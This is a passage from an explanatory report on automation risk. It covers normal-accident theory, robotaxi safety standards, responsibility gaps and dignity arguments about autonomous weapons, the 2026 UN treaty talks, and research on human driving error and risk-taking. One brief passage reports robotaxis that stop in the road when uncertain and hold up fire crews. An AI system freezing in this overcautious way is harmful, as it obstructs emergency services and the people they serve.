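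Critics commonly object that the theory is hard to test. "Inevitable" here means only that an accident will happen eventually, which is true of anything with a constant chance of failing, however small. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers at 1 in 100,000. Either figure makes a loss inevitable in the long run, but on the managers' figure NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Complexity and coupling also have no agreed scale. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find an interaction that someone overlooked, and a safe record doesn't refute the theory because the accident may not have happened yet.

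The US Navy's submarines suggest that accidents can become much rarer even if they remain possible. According to testimony that Scharre cites, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. The difference is too large to be luck, though submarines also improved in other ways. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match this discipline with autonomous weapons. He adds that submarines on peacetime patrol do not face an enemy who is trying to make them malfunction.

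Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for forecasting it. It gives a reason to expect surprises from a fleet of interacting machines, but no way to tell whether one will happen in a year or a century.

### Faults that a good average does not excuse

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) would hold driverless cars to the same standard of negligence as human drivers, in addition to limiting total harm and the shifting of risk to vulnerable groups. A court does not excuse a drunk driver for running a red light just because the driver has gone 40 years without a crash, and they see no reason to excuse software because it has saved lives elsewhere.

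Koopman also rules out unresolved defects of the kind that lead to safety recalls. One such recall concerned Tesla software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and reduced harm overall, Koopman and Widen expect that people would still find them unacceptable, because the manufacturer would have programmed its cars to break the law.

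Crash figures leave out some harms. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody proved that any of these incidents injured someone, but a car that responds to uncertainty by stopping in the road may avoid a crash while holding up an ambulance.

An average crash rate can also make software look safer than it is when the benefit comes from other equipment. If robotaxis crash 10% less often than other cars only because they all have automatic emergency braking, human drivers with the same equipment might crash even less. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*.

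Someone who judges machines by their results can accept much of this, but may disagree about what should happen before a known fault is fixed. A court can ban one reckless driver without affecting anyone else, but every car in a fleet effectively has the same driver. If a city withdrew a whole fleet over one negligent death, and people with twice the fleet's death rate drove those miles instead, more people would die. Koopman acknowledges that it is hard to say how offences should count against a driver shared by a whole fleet.

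### Are people so different?

Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list of robotaxi incidents. Highly trained people can also fail in ways nobody expected. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost their airspeed readings while the aircraft was flying normally. They reacted by stalling it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes this partly to confusing automation, but the pilots still made a strange and fatal error.

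Strange failures alone are also a poor reason to reject a machine, as Piper argued about Waymo. Scharre, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, asks what we should think of cars that cut road deaths by 90% if a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10%. If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, these cars would reduce that to 4,000, so refusing them because the remaining deaths are strange would mean 36,000 more deaths a year.

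The claim that people seldom fail together is harder to dismiss. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count it as a fault when two judges sentence the same crime differently, but Scharre sees variation between soldiers as a safeguard, because thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake. His best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, but another officer might have passed the warning on. People can share a mistake too, as when the crews of Patriot air defence batteries learned to trust their system without question.

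A more general reply is that anyone can object to any new technology by citing a possible danger of unknown size. If that were enough to forbid a technology, nobody could have introduced lifts or vaccines. The argument therefore has to identify how a disaster would happen and roughly how large it could be.

Scharre's version of the argument is better than most because it relies on damage potential, which can be estimated before any accident. It also suggests remedies short of a ban. A company can limit how many of its cars fail together by sending a software update to 1% of them first. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when prices fell by nearly 10% in minutes, regulators added automatic pauses in trading for individual shares. No regulator can pause a war, so the argument is stronger against autonomous weapons than against robotaxis.

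### What evidence would count

If machines fail together more than people do, their accidents should cluster more in time. When crashes are independent, the variance of the daily count is about equal to its average. In the earlier example, the ratio of variance to average is about 1 for the 100 drivers and about 100 for the 100 automated cars. Human crashes also cluster on icy days, so automated cars have to be compared with people driving in the same place at the same time. Jumps in the crash rate after software updates or moves to new cities would also support the argument. Robotaxis have stopped in large groups when a mobile network was overloaded, which shows that shared failures occur, though not that they kill people.

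A long record in which failures stayed confined to a few cars, through many updates, power cuts and storms, would be evidence against the argument. The record would have to be long because a thousand days without a fleet-wide disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one in 333 days. Doubling the number of cars does not change that figure. For weapons, even a long peacetime record would not show how they perform against an enemy looking for a way to make them fail, which is the condition that matters most.

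## The case for keeping some decisions with people whatever the error rates

Data could in principle settle the dispute between people who judge machines by their results and people who fear that many machines will fail at once. Others object to automation for reasons that no crash rate or casualty count would change. They hold that someone must be answerable for each killing or prison sentence, or that whoever decides on it must understand what it does to a person. Philosophers have developed both ideas mainly for weapons, but European law has a similar provision for civilian decisions.

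### Who answers for a killing

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that keep learning while in use. We normally blame a machine's maker or user because one of them could control it, or at least foresee what it would do. If neither can foresee what a learning machine will do, Matthias argued, we cannot fairly blame either of them. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in 2007.

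1. It is wrong to kill in war unless someone can fairly take the blame if the killing was unjustified.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon cannot, because they did not know which targets it would choose and may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly.
3. The commander who sent it cannot, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The weapon cannot, because punishment would mean nothing to it.

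Sparrow concludes that armies must not use autonomous weapons, because nobody can be held responsible for what they do. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control every shot but are too young to bear the blame.

Sparrow's weakest premise is the one about the commander. A commander who can't predict which target a weapon will choose can still know that it may choose a wrong one. A man who lets a fighting dog loose in a playground isn't excused because he didn't know which child it would bite. Likewise, a commander who knows that a weapon may well attack civilians is reckless to release it, and one who ought to have known is negligent. There is a gap in responsibility only if everyone had good reason to trust the weapon and it killed the wrong people anyway.

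The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objected in 2023 that when an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, it resembles an accident, and soldiers have accidents too. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, and neither has one who launches a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

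Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), accepts that soldiers' mistakes often go unpunished but denies that we have to tolerate this. Armies often call failures "mistakes" when somebody could have prevented them. In an example Bo takes from the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, an analyst feels pressed by the commander to give an unrealistic estimate of civilian casualties, the commander relies on it, and when civilians die each of them can blame someone else. AI adds programmers, testers and data labellers to this chain. Bo also thinks it artificial to compare soldiers' errors with machines' errors, because armies mostly plan to use soldiers and machines together, and errors by one often lead to errors by the other.

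People may also blame the wrong person. Bo notes that as airliners became more automated, people kept blaming pilots for accidents even though the pilots controlled less and less of the flight. This is the "moral crumple zone" that Ito described for drivers.

Bo gives good reasons to change the law, but they weaken Sparrow's argument. If courts could trace responsibility back through the people who built, tested and approved a weapon, someone would be answerable, and this reason for forbidding the weapon would no longer apply. Bo expects the law of war crimes to rely less on intent and more on knowledge of risk and failure to supervise. No prosecutor had brought a case over an autonomous weapon when Bo wrote, so nobody knows whether courts could trace responsibility in this way.

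Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and denies that there is any gap. He argues that holding people responsible covers several practices: judging their characters by what they have done, asking them to explain themselves, and imposing sanctions so that they behave differently. A machine has no character to judge, but we can still demand explanations from its makers and correct it or take it out of service. Tigard is right that we could do these things after a wrongful killing. But correcting the machine would not tell a father who wronged his son, and Sparrow thinks killing requires this kind of responsibility.

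Lawmakers can also require compensation without finding anyone at fault. In *War Torts* (2022), Rebecca Crootof proposes that states compensate the civilians they harm in war, even when the attack was lawful. British law on self-driving cars already makes a company responsible for how the car drives. An army could likewise accept liability in advance as a condition of using a weapon.

Liability of this kind meets the need for compensation, which requires only that someone has a duty to pay, but punishment requires a guilty person. If the purpose of punishment is to make armies careful, a large enough payment might work just as well. But payment cannot replace an admission that a particular person did wrong, if relatives are owed one.

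### Dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object to them even if the law ensured that a defence minister resigned and paid compensation whenever one killed a civilian, because they think using the weapon also wrongs the people it was meant to kill. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, gave an influential version of this view in 2012 by comparing war with the courts. A state may not execute someone unless people have considered the case, and Asaro thinks the laws of war similarly assume that a person has judged each killing to be justified.

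1. Anyone who decides to kill or imprison a person owes it to that person to consider the reasons against doing so.
2. Doing this properly requires some understanding of what death or prison is.
3. Software that compares sensor readings with a target profile, or a defendant with past defendants, has no such understanding.

It follows that leaving the decision to software wrongs the person, even if the software picks someone whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

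Soldiers often fall short of this standard too. A gunner who shells a position 15 kilometres away never sees the people in it, and a bomber crew may have only coordinates. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody considered whether to attack that position and could have decided against it. That answer doesn't apply to land mines, but defenders can accept that mines are wrong for the same reason. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they keep maiming civilians long after a war.

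People disagree about whether understanding matters if the behaviour is right. A weapon programmed never to fire on civilians might follow that rule better than soldiers do. But it could not notice that an unfamiliar situation raised a moral question, and it would not care about getting the answer right. People who think this matters point out that we would not knowingly make a psychopath a judge, even one whose sentences had so far matched those of other judges.

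The comparison is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. We expect a psychopath to behave badly when it benefits him, so we may be refusing to take a risk rather than protecting the dignity of defendants. To test the dignity argument fairly, we have to imagine a psychopath whose sentences we know will always be sound. Some people would still not want him to sentence them, but the objection is much weaker.

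### Whether the rules for people fit machines

Sparrow and Asaro both start from principles about how people may harm each other, and it isn't obvious that those principles apply to machines. On a common view, violating someone's rights means breaking a duty to them, and a weapon, like a falling boulder, has no duties. If no person was at fault either, a civilian it kills has apparently suffered bad luck rather than a wrong. That conclusion is hard to accept when an army built the weapon to kill people.

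The rules should probably be stricter for machines in some ways. We partly excuse a terrified conscript who shoots a civilian by mistake, because he had seconds to decide and thought he was about to die. That excuse doesn't apply to a machine, which feels no fear. Arkin compares weapons with soldiers, but if much of what soldiers do wrong is excusable but not permissible, a weapon that does slightly less of it may still do things no army should plan for. Similarly, a driver may, within limits, put her own safety before a stranger's, but a government that approves software for every car has to count both lives equally.

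In other cases, applying the principles to machines makes the rules too lax. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. On some accounts, this is partly because the person who pushes him intends to use him as a tool. A robot has no intentions in that sense, so that part of the reason would not apply if a robot pushed him. But surely nobody can make a wrongful killing acceptable by having a robot do it.

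The easiest way to avoid this result is to ask what the people who use the robot owe the man on the bridge. He has a right not to be pushed, and they sent a device that cannot recognise that right. The dignity argument then concerns whether commanders and judges, who do have duties, may hand over this part of their work. It no longer depends on whether a machine can wrong anyone.

### The right to a human decision

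EU law gives people a right that looks like a peacetime version of the dignity argument. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example. The article makes no exception for software that is more accurate than a person.

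It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, and where the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 also applies to some decisions that a person nominally makes. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise a lender could avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

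The article allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, which would be odd if such decisions insulted people's dignity. It makes more sense as a guarantee that people can contest a decision with someone who has the power to change it. That is closer to Sparrow's concern than to Asaro's, and it doesn't carry over to weapons, because people who have been killed can't contest the decision. French law goes further in the courtroom. Since 1978 it has forbidden courts to base decisions that assess someone's conduct on automated profiling of that person's personality, even with the person's consent.

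### A machine that kills half as many civilians

The view is hardest to defend when everyone knows the machine is better, for example if soldiers would kill 100 civilians in capturing a town and an autonomous weapon would kill 50.

If courts convicted someone for five of the 100 deaths, which is probably a high estimate given what Heller and Bo report, using soldiers instead of the machine would mean five convictions and 50 more dead civilians. This is a bad exchange, since much of the point of punishing unlawful killing is to prevent it. It is hard to see how accountability could outweigh 50 lives, though it is a good reason to choose between two weapons that kill the same number of people.

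Dignity might weigh more, because each of the 50 people suffers the indignity. Let *f* be the number of civilians the machine kills as a fraction of the number soldiers would kill, and let *w* be how bad a death caused by the machine is compared with one caused by a soldier. The machine is worse overall only if

*w* > 1 / *f*

In this example *f* is a half, so being killed by the machine would have to be more than twice as bad as being killed by a soldier. If the machine killed a tenth as many people, being killed by it would have to be more than ten times as bad. Before the battle, when nobody in the town knows who will die, few residents would accept twice the danger so that anyone who killed them would understand what he was doing.

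A defender of dignity can reply that dignity isn't something to weigh. Most of us think the police may not torture one innocent person to stop criminals from torturing two others. But that rule protects someone who would otherwise be safe. In the town, the rule against machines leads to the deaths of people whose dignity it is supposed to protect. Some of the machine's victims might have survived an attack by soldiers, and they have a complaint. But however many of them there are, the people whom only the soldiers would have killed outnumber them by 50.

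Armies can often avoid the choice. If the machine is better because it recognises civilians, they can give it a veto and leave the decision to fire with a soldier. A civilian then dies only if the soldier and the machine both make a mistake. For the same set of possible targets, the two together cannot kill more civilians than the machine would alone, even if the soldier approves everything. Whether a soldier who approves everything is really deciding depends on how well supervision works in practice. The veto is compatible with the dignity argument because it lets the machine spare someone without letting it decide that anyone should die.

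A veto like this takes time and usually needs a radio link, so the dilemma returns if the enemy jams the link. The dilemma doesn't arise for a gun that shoots down missiles, because its targets aren't people.

The example also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If the weapon killed half as many civilians per attack but was so cheap and safe to use that the army attacked three times as often, it would kill 150 civilians instead of 100. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes a 2025 resolution in which states worried that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict. This may be the best practical reason to refuse the weapon in the example, but it still depends on results.

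The claim that people must decide "whatever the error rates" is too strong if the machine's advantage is large and certain and a person can't be kept involved. It is more convincing as a default that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person. That burden is hard to meet at present. Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody could show that a weapon had halved them.

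### What governments want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Better engineering could eventually make a weapon predictable enough to escape the ban on unpredictable weapons, but one that targets people would remain banned however accurate it was. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in a joint appeal, reported in ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

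Some governments use similar language. Egypt's representative said at the UN in 2023 that algorithms must never be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, and that humans must remain accountable, according to Computer Weekly. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office raised the problem of accountability again before this year's talks.

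Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on possible elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version left out ethical considerations, on which the dignity argument depends. It also left out explainability and traceability, without which investigators would struggle to establish who was responsible for an attack.

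The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. In an October vote at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states had called for negotiations.

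The positions of several other military powers are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

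Few opponents of a treaty argued that machines should be free to decide whom to kill. Some states said that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, says Russia and the United States took their position because they wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. The US delegation said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control that same week, according to Antena 3, but it was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The United States had proposed five years for any negotiations, while a dozen states wanted them to finish in one.

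Russia delayed the conference from the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, describes the later changes to the draft in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a binding protocol but still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

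The mandate that the conference finally adopted gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. Løvold sees it as a process that Russia or the United States can veto at any point, and wants supporters of a treaty to pursue one elsewhere. States did this for cluster munitions, which they banned in a separate treaty in 2008. That treaty binds only the countries that join, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined.

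## How well human risk-taking and error are understood

Everyone in this dispute makes assumptions about how people perform. Anyone who judges machines by their results needs comparable figures for people, and Scharre, who prefers to keep soldiers in control, assumes that different soldiers make different mistakes. Bo complains that statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking, and no government knows how often its soldiers shoot at the wrong person. Several other jobs lack such statistics too. Data on driving are better, and the US government knows to within a few per cent how many people died on its roads last spring.

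### Deaths on the road

In the first half of 2026, 16,750 people died on US roads, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, although Americans drove more, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the lowest since 2014 according to Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026). The rate for all of 2025 was higher, at 1.10, but it includes the autumn and early winter. The rate was 1.05 in the first half of 2025, so it must have been close to 1.15 in the second half.

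Chance alone moves a half-year total this large by only about 250 deaths, or 1.5%, in either direction. The rules for counting deaths matter more. Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) reports that the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, estimated 18,460 deaths for the same six months. That is 10% more than NHTSA's figure. The council includes deaths on private property, such as car parks, and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

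The causes of these deaths are less certain than the total. Of the 39,254 people who died in 2024, 11,904 died in crashes involving a drunk driver and 11,288 in crashes involving speeding, according to Potter. The figure for distraction is only 3,208, according to Skeptic. Blood tests can measure a dead driver's alcohol level but can't detect distraction, such as looking at a dashboard screen, so the police often depend on what survivors admit.

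### Where the 94% figure comes from

Supporters of driverless cars often say that people cause 94% of crashes. Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for internet law, lists similar older figures of 95% from a British study in 1980 and 99% from an American one in 2001.

The 94% figure comes from an NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators monitored police and ambulance radio so they could reach the scene before it was cleared and question drivers while their memories were fresh. For each of about 5,470 crashes, they normally chose one *critical reason*, usually the last failure in the chain of events. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) gives the results as national estimates. Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. Of the reasons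 assigned to drivers, 41% were failures to notice something, 33% bad decisions such as driving too fast, and 11% errors in controlling the car. NHTSA warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault.

Two cases from an earlier report to Congress, NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), show why the warning matters. A woman lost control of her pickup truck while overtaking in the rain. Her rear tyres had almost no tread left, but the investigators chose "too fast for conditions" as the critical reason. Another driver went past a stop sign that was completely hidden by leaves, and the investigators chose the sign as the critical reason. Either new tyres or slower driving might have prevented the first crash. Since many crashes have more than one possible remedy, the shares that different remedies would prevent can add up to far more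 than 100%. Better roads and vehicles could therefore still prevent many of the 94% of crashes attributed to drivers. Leah Shahum, who runs the road safety group Vision Zero Network, complains in Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the figure discourages communities from making such improvements.

The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when a larger share of drivers are drunk or drowsy. It covered only crashes in which a car needed towing, which excludes many collisions with pedestrians. Investigators mostly inspected vehicles from the outside, so they could easily overlook a hidden mechanical fault.

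Even a perfect survey of human error would not show how many crashes machines would prevent. That depends on two other quantities:

crashes with machines ÷ crashes with people = 1 − *s* + *n*

where *s* is the share of human crashes that the machines avoid and *n* is the number of new crashes they cause, as a fraction of the human total. Machines would prevent 94% of crashes if they avoided every crash in which a driver had made the last mistake and never caused one of their own.

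Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* to estimate *s* for cars that see better than people and are never drunk, ill or asleep, but otherwise take the same risks. They work for IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), errors of perception alone accounted for 23% of the crashes and incapacitated drivers for another 10%, so these cars would prevent about a third. The estimate optimistically assumes that sensors never fail, but it also assumes that the cars speed and tailgate as people do. Such decisions contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and a manufacturer can program its cars not to make them. Automated cars could then prevent more than a third of crashes, and if Piper's figures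 are right, Waymo has already achieved a much larger reduction in serious ones.

### What cameras in ordinary cars recorded

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) recorded what drivers did, which crash investigators otherwise have to reconstruct. Researchers at Virginia Tech installed cameras and sensors in 100 cars around Washington, DC, and left people to drive as usual for about a year. The study covered 241 drivers and about two million miles. Most of the cars belonged to the drivers, who seemed to forget about the cameras within an hour. They had 82 crashes, including very minor ones, but only 15 were reported to the police, which complicates any comparison with robotaxis whose owners report every minor collision.

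In almost 80% of the crashes, the driver had looked away from the road just beforehand. Earlier estimates of the share of crashes caused by distraction were about 25%. In all 14 crashes into a vehicle ahead, that vehicle had stopped. When the vehicle ahead was still moving, drivers who looked up late generally had enough time to react.

Drivers also look away constantly without crashing, so the 80% does not show how dangerous it is. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, compared the crashes and near-crashes with 20,000 six-second clips of ordinary driving. In 54% of the ordinary clips, the driver was doing something unrelated to driving. The researchers measured the danger of each activity with an *odds ratio*:

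odds ratio = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of crashes and near-crashes with and without the activity, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of ordinary clips with and without it. A ratio of 1 means that the activity makes no difference.

| What the driver was doing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Driving while drowsy | 4 to 6 |
| A task that needs several glances or button presses | about 3 |
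| Dialling a hand-held phone | 2.8 |
| Talking or listening on a hand-held phone | 1.3 |
| Checking mirrors and other looking around needed for driving | 0.45 |

The ratio for talking was too close to 1 to rule out chance. Dialling was clearly more dangerous, but drivers spent much less time on it, and the researchers attributed about 3.6% of crashes and near-crashes to each activity.

Drivers also differed greatly. According to NHTSA, about 7% had no crash, near-crash or lesser incident, while the worst 7% each had at least three crashes or minor collisions. Drivers who were often inattentive in ordinary clips also had more crashes and near-crashes involving inattention, with a correlation of 0.72. This correlation may be inflated because the researchers took more ordinary clips from cars that had more incidents, so a simple count of inattentive clips would rise with the number of incidents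 even if all drivers were equally attentive.

A later project recorded more than 3,500 drivers at six American sites over more than 30 million miles. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and Hankey, 2016) analysed 905 crashes from the project that involved injury or property damage, enough to leave out near-crashes. Error, impairment, fatigue or distraction was present in almost 90% of the crashes. The study compared them with "model driving", clips in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that driving well above the speed limit carried about 13 times the risk of model driving, and visible anger or sadness nearly ten times. Distraction doubled the risk, and drivers were distracted more than half the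 time.

These ratios are high partly because the comparison is with model driving, as Dingus acknowledges in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*. In *Distractions and emotions*, Hankey (2016), one of the co-authors, puts the risk of hand-held phone use at nearly four times that of model driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018) compared texting with driving without any visible second task and found an odds ratio of 2.2, with a margin of error from 1.07 to 4.63. Texting therefore very probably raises the odds of a crash, but the true increase could be as small as 7% or more than fourfold.

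Government figures put drowsiness in only 1% to 2% of crashes, according to *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018). But when the researchers used camera footage to measure how far drivers' eyelids had closed, they found signs of drowsiness in about 10% of the 905 crashes they studied. They found the same signs in about 6% of ordinary driving, so drowsiness may not have caused all of those crashes.

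Rare, extreme behaviour is harder to describe even with good recordings. Many traffic simulations assume that drivers' departures from their expected acceleration follow a bell curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested this on recordings from three continents and found far more extreme departures than a bell curve allows. They propose this formula for the chance δ of a departure larger than *x* standard deviations:

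δ = (1 + *x* / *a*)^(1/*k*)

where *a* is positive, *k* is negative, and both come from the data. With their values for one stretch of German motorway (*a* = 2.21, *k* = −0.223), a departure of more than five standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 200. On a bell curve it would be about 1 in 1.7 million. Most such departures are only hard braking or acceleration, but a simulation that leaves them out will make human drivers look safer than they are. The same formula fitted automated vehicles about equally well, so extreme behaviour is not peculiar to people.

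### Whether drivers use up their safety

A crash rate measured in one kind of car may not hold in another, because drivers may respond to a safer car by driving less carefully, which economists call *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued from data on American road deaths that drivers had offset the whole benefit of the safety equipment that the US government had begun to require in the 1960s. Suppose seat belts cut the chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but drivers feel so much safer that they crash 25% more often. Just as many drivers would die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and pedestrians, who have no belts, would be worse off.

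In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a theory called *risk homeostasis*. He argued that drivers, like a thermostat, keep their risk near a set level, which is the amount they are willing to accept. If a better road or car lowers their risk, they drive faster, pay less attention or travel more until it returns to that level. If so, accidents would fall in the long run only if people became willing to accept less risk.

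Wilde's favourite evidence was an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s. Some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Over three years the company recorded 747 accidents, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share. Observers who rode as passengers, without telling the drivers why, noticed that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The next year, the company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, and accidents fell in both groups.

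The observers' notes are good evidence that the drivers adapted. The accident counts are weaker evidence that they adapted completely, because the researchers had only 747 accidents and could easily have missed a true difference of 10%. Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang of NHTSA examined many more crashes in 2009 and found that anti-lock brakes in cars reduced non-fatal crashes by 6% but had almost no effect on fatal ones.

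Other equipment has done much better. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by between a third and two-thirds, depending on the type of vehicle. Drivers seldom notice it working, which may be why it does not lead them to take more risks. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states before and after they made seat belts compulsory. They found that belts saved people in cars, with no sign of the increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths that would follow from Peltzman's argument.

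National figures are also hard to reconcile with a fixed level of accepted risk. Between 1966 and 2024, US road deaths fell from about 5.5 to 1.19 per 100 million miles. Deaths per 100,000 people also fell, from about 26 to fewer than 12, so Wilde could not fully explain the change by saying that people used their safer cars to travel further. He could still say that Americans had come to want less risk, but unless someone measures that wish separately, his theory would fit any outcome.

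It is still plausible that drivers partly compensate for risk. *Investigating speed-safety association* cites recordings in which drivers were more often distracted in clear weather and light traffic, when distraction was less dangerous. But drivers do not always adjust enough. In an analysis of recordings from the larger camera project, drivers who texted on a free-flowing motorway slowed down only slightly.

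### Whether tests can pick out risky people

If some people cause far more accidents than others, an employer or army might try to identify them in advance. Psychologists mainly do this by asking people how willing they are to take risks, or by setting tasks with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a virtual balloon that pays more with each pump but may burst.

In a 2017 study in Science Advances, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, tasks, and questions about how often they did risky things in real life. Answers to the questionnaires matched one another fairly well, and also matched activities such as smoking. But they were only weakly related to how people behaved in the tasks, and results on different tasks were barely related to one another. When 109 of the participants returned six months later,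 a general score based mainly on the questionnaires had hardly changed, whereas results on the tasks were much less stable.

A weak correlation is of little use for choosing individuals. Suppose scores on a task have a correlation of 0.1 with how dangerously people drive, and both follow a bell curve. Of the people who score above average on the task, only about 53% will be more dangerous drivers than average, which is barely better than chance. With a correlation of 0.72, about 76% would be. Frey's results suggest that what people say about their own habits is a better guide than a laboratory game, but job applicants have a reason to lie. A driving record avoids that problem, but soldiers and nuclear plant operators rarely have a comparable record for the emergencies that matter most.

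### Estimating errors in the control room

Operators have caused too few meltdowns for nuclear regulators to calculate a rate. Since the 1960s, engineers have instead estimated the probability of operators' errors from the nature of the task, in a field called *human reliability analysis*. One of the simplest methods is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

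The analyst starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem or 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, such as available time, stress, training and the design of the controls, and multiplies the nominal probability by a factor for each. Suppose a crew has to work out which pipe has broken. They have barely enough time (×10) and are under high stress (×2), and the instruments are badly designed (×10). The other five conditions are normal, so each has a factor of 1.

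0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2

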